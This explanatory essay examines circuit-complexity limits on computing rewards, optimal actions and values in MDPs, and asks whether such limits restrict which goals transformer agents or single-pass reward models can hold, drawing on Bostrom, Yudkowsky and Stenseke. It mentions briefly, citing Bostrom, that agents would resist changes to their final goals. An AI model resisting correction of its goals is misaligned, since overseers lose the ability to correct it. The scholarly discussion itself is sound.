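The last state has value 0 because flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so an agent that starts with three 1s can't reach 0000. In general, the value is n − k/2 if the number k of 1s is even, and 0 if k is odd.

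Circuits in AC0, which have constant depth and no majority gates, can compute the reward and the transition. They can also compute the best action, which is to flip the first two 1s, because a circuit can test all pairs of positions at once. But they cannot compute the value. The value is nonzero exactly when k is even, so taking the OR of its binary digits would compute parity, which is not in AC0.

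### A value function that only requires counting

The main theorem of Zhu and colleagues covers a broader family of MDPs. A state contains n bits and a counter that points to one of them. In each step, the agent either flips the current bit or advances the counter. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that starts with the counter at its last position and the n bits matching a target string.

Suppose n = 7, the agent has 15 steps, and d bits differ from the target. Moving the counter from its starting position to the end takes 7 steps and the flips take d more, so the agent collects a reward in the remaining steps:

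V* = 15 − 7 − d = 8 − d.

A circuit that computes the value therefore also gives d. In binary, d has three digits, and the first is 1 exactly when d is at least 4, that is, when more than half of the seven bits are wrong. The same argument holds for every n of the form 2^b − 1, so a circuit for the value would also compute majority. Majority is not in AC0, so neither is the value. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for MDPs in which flips take effect only under a randomly drawn condition.

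The claim that computing the value at constant depth requires exponential size holds only for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A single majority gate computes majority, so the proof rules out AC0 but not TC0, which allows such gates. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that feedforward networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial size can represent the reward, the transition, the best action and the value in this family of decision problems.

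The theorem shows that transformers cannot compute the value if they have constant precision and round after every addition, because these transformers stay within AC0. It does not rule out log-precision transformers, which can count by averaging.

### When the best action is NP-complete

Feng and Zhong wanted a larger gap, so they built MDPs around harder problems. The class NP contains the problems for which a Turing machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Its hardest members, the NP-complete problems, include 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables u1, u2, … makes a formula true. An example is

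(u1 OR u2 OR NOT u3) AND (NOT u1 OR u2 OR u3) AND (NOT u1 OR NOT u2 OR NOT u3).

Making u2 true and the other two false satisfies all three clauses.

A state in the 3SAT MDP contains a formula with n clauses, a setting for each of n variables, and a step counter. In the first step, the agent either gives up or tries. If it gives up, it receives a reward of 0.5 at the end. If it tries, it sets one variable per step, then receives 1 if its settings satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise.

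The reward and the transition are in AC0. To compute the reward, a circuit looks up the setting of each variable, applies an OR gate to each clause and then an AND gate to all the clauses. The transition changes only one variable and the counter. The best first action is much harder to compute, because the agent should try only if the formula is satisfiable. The value of the starting state is 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0.5 for an unsatisfiable one.

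To prove this hardness, Feng and Zhong reduce 3SAT to the choice of the first action. They take any 3SAT formula and add clauses that are always true, such as (u1 OR NOT u1 OR u1), until it has the required length. The best first action is then "try" exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, which is also exactly when the total reward for trying and then acting optimally exceeds 3/4. Computing the best action and computing the value are both in NP, because a machine can quickly check a satisfying assignment, so both problems are NP-complete.

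Feng and Zhong conclude that no log-precision transformer with constant depth and polynomial width can compute the best action or the value, assuming TC0 ≠ NP. This assumption is safer than most in the field, since either TC0 ≠ NC1 or P ≠ NP would imply it. They extend the construction to every NP-complete problem by letting the actions choose between the possible next steps of a nondeterministic Turing machine. This extension requires P ≠ NP unless the reductions have shallow circuits, because the usual definition of NP-completeness allows any polynomial-time reduction.

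The 3SAT result has little to do with depth. Transformers that generate polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P, so if P ≠ NP, a chain of thought of polynomial length cannot find the best action for every formula either. Liu and colleagues write in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that the obstacle for problems beyond P is an exponential amount of computation, not a lack of sequential steps.

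### When the value is harder than the best action

Depth matters more in the other MDP that Feng and Zhong construct. Each state contains a circuit with n nodes and the values of the nodes the agent has evaluated so far. Each action selects a node. If the values of its inputs are known, the next state records the node's value. The reward depends on whether the last node, the circuit's output, has the value 1.

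Take a circuit with four nodes, where node 1 is the constant 1, node 2 is the constant 0, node 3 is NOT node 2, and node 4 is node 1 AND node 3. Evaluating them in order gives the records

????, 1???, 10??, 101?, 1011.

The output is 1, so the agent receives its reward.

A good rule is to select the lowest-numbered node whose inputs are known but whose value is not. AC0 circuits can apply this rule by checking all nodes at once, and they can also compute the reward and the transition. The value of the starting state, however, equals the circuit's output, so computing it means evaluating the circuit, which is P-complete. If TC0 ≠ P, no log-precision transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can compute this value for all circuits, even though such a transformer can choose the best action in every state.

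The definition needs a small correction for this to hold. Feng and Zhong give the agent a reward at every step when the output node has the value 1. An agent therefore loses a step of reward if it evaluates a node that the output doesn't depend on, so selecting the lowest-numbered node is not always optimal. If the agent receives the reward only once, at the end, this rule is optimal and computing the value is still P-complete.

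The best action is easy to choose here because the state already stores the results of all earlier steps, so the agent only has to find the next step. To compute the value, it would have to predict the results of steps it has not yet taken.

The reverse gap is impossible when the number of actions is at most polynomial. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Feng and Zhong point out that, given a circuit for Q*, one can compare all the actions in parallel and pick the one with the highest value. Finding the best action is therefore never much harder than computing Q*.

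However, the reward and the transition are not always the easiest functions to compute. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that an MDP can have very complex transitions and a reward that is always zero. Every action is then optimal and every value is zero, so only the transition is hard to compute.

| MDP | Reward and transition | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping two bits | AC0 | AC0 | TC0 but not AC0 |
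| 3SAT | AC0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit evaluation, one reward at the end | AC0 | AC0 | P-complete |
| Complex transitions, no reward | Can be hard | Trivial | Trivial |

### Planning from a complete description

In these examples, the rules of the MDP are fixed and the input is a single state. In planning, the input is the whole MDP (every state, action, transition probability and reward), and the task is to find the best policy. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete.

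The standard method works backwards from the last step. When actions have random outcomes, the value is the average total reward, and with h for the current step it satisfies

V_h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_(h+1)(s′)].

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Each round can handle all states in parallel but needs the previous round's results, so 1,000 steps take 1,000 rounds.

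If every action has only one possible outcome, path doubling is faster. It records the best total reward for each pair of states and doubles the path length each round, so 1,024 steps take 10 rounds. This doesn't work when outcomes are random, because the agent can't choose the state where the first half of its plan will end. It can only choose among probability distributions over those states, and a table with one best total for each pair of states doesn't contain enough information to compare them.

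Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the 1987 result as a reason to expect that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in one forward pass. That expectation is reasonable for a model that reads the description of an unfamiliar MDP in its prompt. It doesn't apply to a network that learned a policy for one particular MDP in training, because a table of best actions is enough for a fixed, finite set of states.

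Liu and colleagues argue that learning a policy also takes many sequential steps. Common training methods estimate a policy's total reward by following it through the MDP. Running many copies in parallel makes the estimate less noisy, but each copy must still go through its states in order, unless the transitions have a shortcut. One could guess sequences of states and check them in parallel, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with their length. This argument is about training, so it does not limit what the finished network can compute in one pass.

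As evidence that sequential computation helps, Liu and colleagues cite experiments on the board game Hex, in which programs played better when they searched more positions before each move. They also cite a simulated humanoid task, in which networks with 8 layers and a width of 256 did better than networks with 4 layers and a width of 4,096, even though the wider networks had roughly 128 times as many weights in their hidden layers. Depth clearly helped, but the complexity classes don't explain why, because the task's inputs have a fixed size.

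### Rewards that depend on the order of events

The reward was easy to compute in all the hard examples above because theorists built them that way. But evaluating a reward can also require more than constant depth.

Suppose five parcels, A to E, lie on shelves 1 to 5, and a worker rearranges them with the moves P and Q from the A5 examples. P rotates the parcels on shelves 1, 2 and 3, and Q rotates those on shelves 3, 4 and 5. The worker's goal is to have parcel A on shelf 5 after n moves. A model receives the move log and must output a reward of 1 if the worker met the goal and 0 otherwise. The table shows which shelf holds parcel A.

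| Log | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, P, Q | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| P, P, Q, Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both logs contain two Ps and two Qs, but only the second meets the goal, so counting the moves is not enough. In the worst case, following even one parcel is at least as hard as the A5 word problem, because Barrington's construction can encode a circuit's output in A's final shelf alone. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can compute this reward in a single pass for logs of every length.

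If the worker's goal is instead to make at least as many P moves as Q moves, both logs meet it, and one threshold gate can decide it for any number of moves. The input is the same and the goal still depends on every move, but the order of the moves no longer matters.

The difficulty also depends on the model's input. If the model receives the final arrangement, such as BCDEA, it can check the fifth letter and ignore the history. Each pass is also easy if the model writes down A's current shelf after every move. The bound does not imply that a large released model must fail on a log of 1,000 moves in a single pass, since 45 layers with suitable weights are enough for that length.

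| Input | Goal | Cost of evaluating the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Final arrangement | A is on shelf 5 | One lookup |
| Log of n moves | At least as many Ps as Qs | TC0 |
| Log of n moves | A is on shelf 5 | NC1-complete |
| Circuit with n nodes | The circuit outputs 1 | P-complete |

The last row is the circuit-evaluation MDP compressed into one step. The agent no longer evaluates the nodes, so whoever computes the reward has to. How a theorist divides a task into states and steps can therefore determine whether the difficulty lies in the reward or in the value.

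### Approximately good decisions

Most of these hardness results concern exact answers on the hardest inputs. An agent that does well most of the time may need much less computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate parallel solution may be accurate enough for practical use.

One common simplification is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t for some γ below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after T steps changes the value by at most

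γ^T / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and T = 50, this is about 0.05, while the largest possible value is 10. The required T depends on the accuracy and on γ, but not on the size of the state. If the reward and the transition are in TC0 and each action has only one possible outcome, a TC0 circuit can therefore approximate the value to any fixed accuracy by trying every sequence of T actions in parallel and taking the best. With two actions and T = 50, there are about 10^15 sequences, so the circuit is shallow but impractically large. This argument doesn't apply to the hard MDPs above, because their only reward comes at the end and is not discounted.

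In the 3SAT MDP, an agent that always gives up at the start receives a reward of 0.5, which is at least half of the best possible reward. Guaranteeing more than half is as hard as acting optimally, because the only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. A fixed policy that always gets more than half of the best reward must therefore be optimal for every formula.

Liu and colleagues construct an MDP in which even a weak guarantee is hard to achieve. The MDP uses circuits of alternating AND and OR gates, where a gate's depth is its distance from the inputs. The agent sees one such circuit with its input bits, alongside a chain of k gates that all output 1. The first gate it chooses commits it to either the circuit or the chain, and it can then choose more gates there. At the end, if all the chosen gates output 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it receives nothing.

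Suppose the deepest gate with output 1 in the circuit has depth 10, and the agent always gets at least half of the best possible reward. The agent must choose the circuit if k is below 5 and the chain if k is above 20, so its choice switches somewhere in between. We can estimate the depth to within about a factor of two by offering the agent chains of every length in parallel and finding where its choice switches. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth to within any constant factor is P-complete.

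Therefore, if some problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a power of log n, then no approximately optimal policy for this MDP has such circuits either. This assumption is stronger than TC0 ≠ P, but it also rules out looped transformers with (log n)^d repetitions, for every fixed d.

### Typical cases and trained networks

The constructed MDPs provide little information about typical inputs. If we draw the formulas in the 3SAT MDP at random, nearly all long ones are satisfiable, because they have only one clause per variable and random 3SAT formulas usually stay satisfiable up to about four clauses per variable. "Try" is then almost always the best first action, so the agent can choose it without any computation, though it still has to find good settings afterwards.

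The parcel goal, by contrast, is probably hard on random inputs too. If each move is a uniformly random element of A5, parcel A ends on shelf 5 one time in five, so a model that always outputs a reward of 0 is right 80% of the time. The argument in *Ceiling of a Task* that turns any list of moves into a random one also applies to this goal. If a shallow circuit were right noticeably more than 80% of the time, its output statistics would differ for each of the 60 possible products, and a larger shallow circuit could use them to recover the full product of any list. So, under the same assumption as before, no shallow circuit can beat 80% by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the log gets longer. As with the full product, this holds only if the moves mix the parcels thoroughly.

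Both groups also measured how well small networks approximate these functions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on five tasks and fitted small feedforward networks to the transition, the reward and Q*. In every task, the relative error was much larger for Q* than for the other two. Feng and Zhong ran a similar test on four tasks and included the best action. The error for the best action was always smaller than for Q* but larger than for the reward and the transition.

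The ranking matches the theory, but the theory doesn't predict it for these tasks, because their states have a fixed size. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues also used the output of another fixed-depth neural network as the stand-in for Q*, so a shallow network could represent it by construction. They got the same ranking when they estimated Q* from simulated runs instead. These experiments therefore suggest that value functions are harder for small networks to fit in practice, but not that computing them takes more sequential steps than such networks have.

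## Whether the bounds restrict which goals an agent can hold

If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can compute certain rewards in a single pass on inputs of every length. If this meant that an agent built from such a transformer could not have the corresponding goals, it would seem to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

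### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An extremely intelligent AI might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

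Bostrom allows for some weak constraints on which goals an agent can hold. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complex goal. To have a goal, an agent may also need to connect it to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power. The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they liked.

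In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky states the thesis in computational terms: "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." He imagines aliens who pay people to make paperclips. People could estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce and search for plans that produce many. According to the weak form of the thesis, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake is therefore possible. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because it faces no difficulty beyond the same estimation and search.

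This wording makes an exception for goals that nobody could pursue. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making the SHA512 hash of a description of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 scrambles any file into a 512-bit number. Nobody knows a method much better than trial and error for finding a file with a chosen hash, and trial and error would take about 2^512 attempts. People therefore wouldn't know how to pursue this goal, however much the aliens paid them.

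### Does the exception cover the TC0 bound?

No published work seems to apply the TC0 bound to the orthogonality thesis, so the answer has to be an inference from two separate literatures.

Suppose the aliens pay for every log of P and Q moves that ends with parcel A on shelf 5. If TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can't check this in one pass for logs of every length. But a person can check it by writing down the parcel's shelf after each move, and an ordinary computer can process a million moves in well under a second. So the goal is not intractable in Yudkowsky's sense.

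The bound doesn't contradict the strong form either, which is only the claim that wanting something is no harder than pursuing it for pay. A transformer paid by the aliens to get parcel A onto shelf 5 would have to follow the same log as one that wanted it there for its own sake, and both would need the same number of steps.

Another of Yudkowsky's caveats applies more closely to the bound. He writes on Arbital that the thesis concerns the whole range of possible designs, and that a particular design may be incompatible with some goals. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and could not easily care about how many diamonds exist. A system that has to judge every outcome in one forward pass would also be restricted in which goals it could hold.

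The tractability exception applies to the decision problem that Feng and Zhong built from 3SAT. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best action in every state, regardless of the agent's architecture or how well it uses its generated tokens.

### Reward models that score in one pass

The restriction matters in practice because single-pass judges are common. A reward model is a network that scores another model's outputs, often in one pass, and developers use those scores in training. If the correct score lies outside TC0, every single-pass reward model makes mistakes on some inputs, however developers train it, and so rewards something slightly different from what they intended.

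If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth reward model can always tell whether a claimed product of a list of A5 elements is correct. If one could, 60 copies could test the 60 possible products in parallel, and the accepted one would be the answer. This would solve the A5 problem at constant depth, which would imply that TC0 equals NC1.

On random lists, the mistakes are also frequent. Let p be the probability that the reward model accepts a correct claim, and q the probability that it accepts a randomly chosen wrong one. A circuit can use the reward model to guess the product. It picks one of the 60 candidates at random and keeps it if the reward model accepts it. Otherwise, it switches to one of the other 59 at random. The guess is right with probability

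(1/60)·p + (59/60)·(1 − q)·(1/59) = (1 + p − q)/60.

If the assumption behind that ceiling holds, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than 1/60 on long, uniformly random lists. So p and q must be almost equal, and the reward model accepts correct and incorrect claims at about the same rate. If half the claims are correct, it judges only about half of them correctly.

A vote among ten reward models would have the same problem, because a fixed number of passes still amounts to a shallow circuit.

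### When the judge can see the work

A single-pass judge can do much better if it is also given the steps the other model took to reach its answer. *Ceiling of a Task* discusses process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a chain of thought. If the chain records the running product after every move, a process reward model can check all the steps in parallel, so one pass is enough for a list of any length. But if the chain skips a stretch of moves that grows with the list, the reward model has to compute the product of those moves itself, and a fixed number of layers is eventually too few.

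Developers can therefore use a single-pass judge for some goals outside TC0, provided that the model they are training writes out its steps. They would have to reward the steps as well as the conclusion, since otherwise the judge would again be evaluating the conclusion alone.

*Ceiling of a Task* also states that if a chain contains only its conclusion, any shallow method of verifying the conclusion would be a shallow method of solving the problem. This is true of A5, where a circuit can try all 60 answers, but not of every problem. Deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution without negative entries is P-complete, but checking a proposed solution requires only multiplication, addition and comparison, which TC0 circuits can do. So a single pass can recognise success at some tasks it could not carry out.

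Some systems go further and make their decisions in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* gives the example of Jev, a transformer from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible answer. Its intended uses include classification, routing requests and guardrails, which decide whether to allow an action. The paper treats these as tasks that shallow circuits can do perfectly, but for guardrails this depends on the rule. If a rule depends on whether a file is public now, and a log records each time someone made it public or private, attention can find the last entry, which is the only one that matters. But finding the current administrator from a log of how five accounts swapped roles is the same as the parcel problem.

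### Three senses of holding a goal

A commenter on Arbital objected that the argument from tractability concerns how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. Dividing "holding a goal" into three abilities helps show what the TC0 bound restricts.

| Ability | What the agent must do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the goal | Store a description of it | Memory |
| Evaluating the goal | Work out how well an outcome meets it | The TC0 bound, if the agent has a fixed number of passes |
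| Acting optimally for the goal | Find the best action | The TC0 bound, if the agent has a fixed number of passes; for some goals, NP-hardness even with a long chain of thought |

An agent can have any of these abilities without the others. The goal of having parcel A on shelf 5 fits into a short sentence, yet evaluating it from a log is NC1-complete. Acting optimally is easy again if the agent can see where the parcel is:

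- If A is on shelf 1, 2 or 5, do P.
- If A is on shelf 3 or 4, do Q.

This rule brings the parcel to shelf 5 in at most four moves and then keeps it there. An agent could follow it forever, with one pass per move, even if it could never tell from a long log alone whether it had succeeded. But if the agent saw only the log and not the shelves, choosing the next move would be as hard as evaluating the goal.

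A shallow circuit can check whether a given assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies a 3SAT formula, but deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is NP-complete.

Representing a goal doesn't seem to be enough to hold it, because a hard drive that stores a sentence about parcels doesn't want anything. Bostrom addresses this by saying that a goal may need to play a part in the agent's decisions. Requiring optimal action seems too strict, since a chess player can want to win without knowing the best move. Evaluation is closer to what people usually mean by holding a goal, but they rarely expect the evaluation to be exact and instantaneous.

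### How an agent can avoid single-pass evaluation

An agent can refer to a goal without working out what it requires. A comment on Arbital gives the example of wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope. The agent can earn money, guard the envelope and leave it unopened until a choice depends on the contents. The comment adds that if even a short reference takes up more space than the simplest goals, agents with complex goals could be less efficient.

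When the agent does need to evaluate the goal, it can usually take more than one pass. It can write down the parcel's shelf after every move, repeat its layers or run a program. It can also keep a record in memory, so that each new move requires only one update. These options take time, and a developer who needs millions of scores a day may prefer a faster single-pass judge. But then the limit comes from the developer's choice of system rather than from the goal.

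Approximate evaluation is sometimes good enough, depending on which inputs the agent meets. On the A5 problem, for example, a single pass can do well on lists where only a few moves change anything, but not on long random lists. Nobody knows, from the theory or otherwise, how accurately a single pass could evaluate goals such as writing helpful answers or running a company well.

Real inputs may also be too short for the limit to matter, since a deep transformer with suitable weights could follow the parcel through very long logs in one pass. No similar construction is known for P-complete goals, so a single-pass judge might fail on much shorter inputs. The theorems don't give the length at which it would fail.

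These replies show that a transformer agent can hold goals it can't evaluate in one pass. They don't apply to a system that has only one pass and receives inputs that require more computation than that pass can perform.

### A mistaken goal or a different one

Suppose a reward model scores short parcel logs correctly and long ones at random. We could say that it has the intended goal and makes mistakes on long logs, or that its goal is whatever function it computes. Both descriptions fit its scores, so we can't use the TC0 bound to decide which is right.

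Giving a system more time could provide some evidence about its goal. If it revises its score after writing out the parcel's positions, and then acts on the revised score, it makes sense to call the first score a mistake. If it ignores the result and keeps acting on the first score, the simpler function better describes its goal. No published experiment seems to compare these cases for a goal with a known ceiling.

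The computation needed to evaluate a goal could also lead an agent to change it over time. Bostrom expects most agents to resist changes to their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. But he thinks an agent might have reason to discard a part of a goal that takes a lot of resources to store or process and will probably never affect a decision. If so, agents might rarely keep goals that take a lot of computation to evaluate, even though such goals are possible.

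According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful AI with limited resources, though he doesn't consider this the most likely outcome. One possible reason is that training can only properly supervise goals that are direct functions of sensory data. Such a restriction would be bad because the excluded goals might include those that are friendly to humans.

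His concern is about supervision rather than circuit depth, but it would apply to single-pass reward models. Such a model cannot reliably reward progress towards a goal it cannot evaluate. Training might still produce an agent with that goal, because the agent could learn it from simpler cases or from text, and an agent's goals need not match the reward model used to train it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed in the comments about how much inefficiency the thesis permits. Yudkowsky would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that the ratio must approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated. By his standard, even a small permanent loss of efficiency from having one goal rather than another would count against the thesis. Needing a longer chain of thought isn't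 necessarily such a loss, because an agent paid to pursue the same goal would need it too.

### Moral theories that nobody can follow exactly

An agent does not have to be able to evaluate a goal exactly to hold it, since people hold many moral goals that they cannot evaluate exactly. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) finds that most of the computations moral theories seem to demand become intractable if the agent has to find the best answer.

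Stenseke starts with a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good alone but terrible together, so finding the best salad can require comparing every combination. With 30 ingredients, there are

2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823

possible salads, and at one per second the comparison takes 34 years. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, leads to the same problem when actions interact. This is so even if the agent can look up the value of any plan in a single step. If the order of actions matters too, the number of plans grows faster still. Four actions give 15 possible combinations but 64 ordered plans.

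Without such a lookup, the agent also has to predict what its actions will cause. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with the probabilities that link them. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy.

Moral rules can be much quicker to apply, but someone has to choose and justify them. Finding the rule that would produce the best joint result if everyone followed it can be NP-hard too. Virtue ethics emphasises learning from experience, which similarly moves much of the computation into training.

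*On the computational complexity of action evaluations* ranks moral theories by the time they need to evaluate an action. In its ranking, hedonism takes less time than consequentialism or deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. Stenseke is sceptical of such comparisons because the result depends on how one turns a theory into a computational problem. For example, deontology is easy to compute if it means checking a list of forbidden acts, but not if it means following only rules that everyone could accept.

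Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that P differs from NP and that no physical computer is vastly faster than a Turing machine. The results concern only exact answers in the worst case, and Stenseke acknowledges that small problems may cause no difficulty and that good heuristics may be enough in practice.

The same limits would apply to people if human thinking is a form of computation, as Stenseke cautiously suggests. We still call someone a consequentialist if they care about outcomes but rely on rules of thumb instead of comparing a billion plans. Stenseke also points out that an agent might better meet the standards of one moral theory by using another to make its decisions. An AI could likewise hold a goal that it cannot evaluate exactly and choose its actions with a test that takes less computation.

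A person who judges too quickly can reconsider, which is partly why others accept that the person cares about the outcome rather than the rule of thumb. A language model that reasons before it answers can also reconsider, but a single-pass reward model cannot. The comparison with people therefore gives more support to the view that reasoning agents can hold goals about outcomes than to the view that the reward models that score them can.

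Stenseke does not consider circuit complexity, and there seems to be no published account of which moral theories a single pass could apply. Some cases follow from results about TC0. If the input lists how well off each person is, a single pass can compute total welfare, because TC0 circuits can add n numbers. It can also find the welfare of the worst-off person by comparing all pairs. But under a theory of property on which people own whatever they received in voluntary exchanges, the judge has to know who owned what at each point. If five people keep trading five items and the judge sees only the record of trades, deciding who rightfully owns an item is the parcel problem again.
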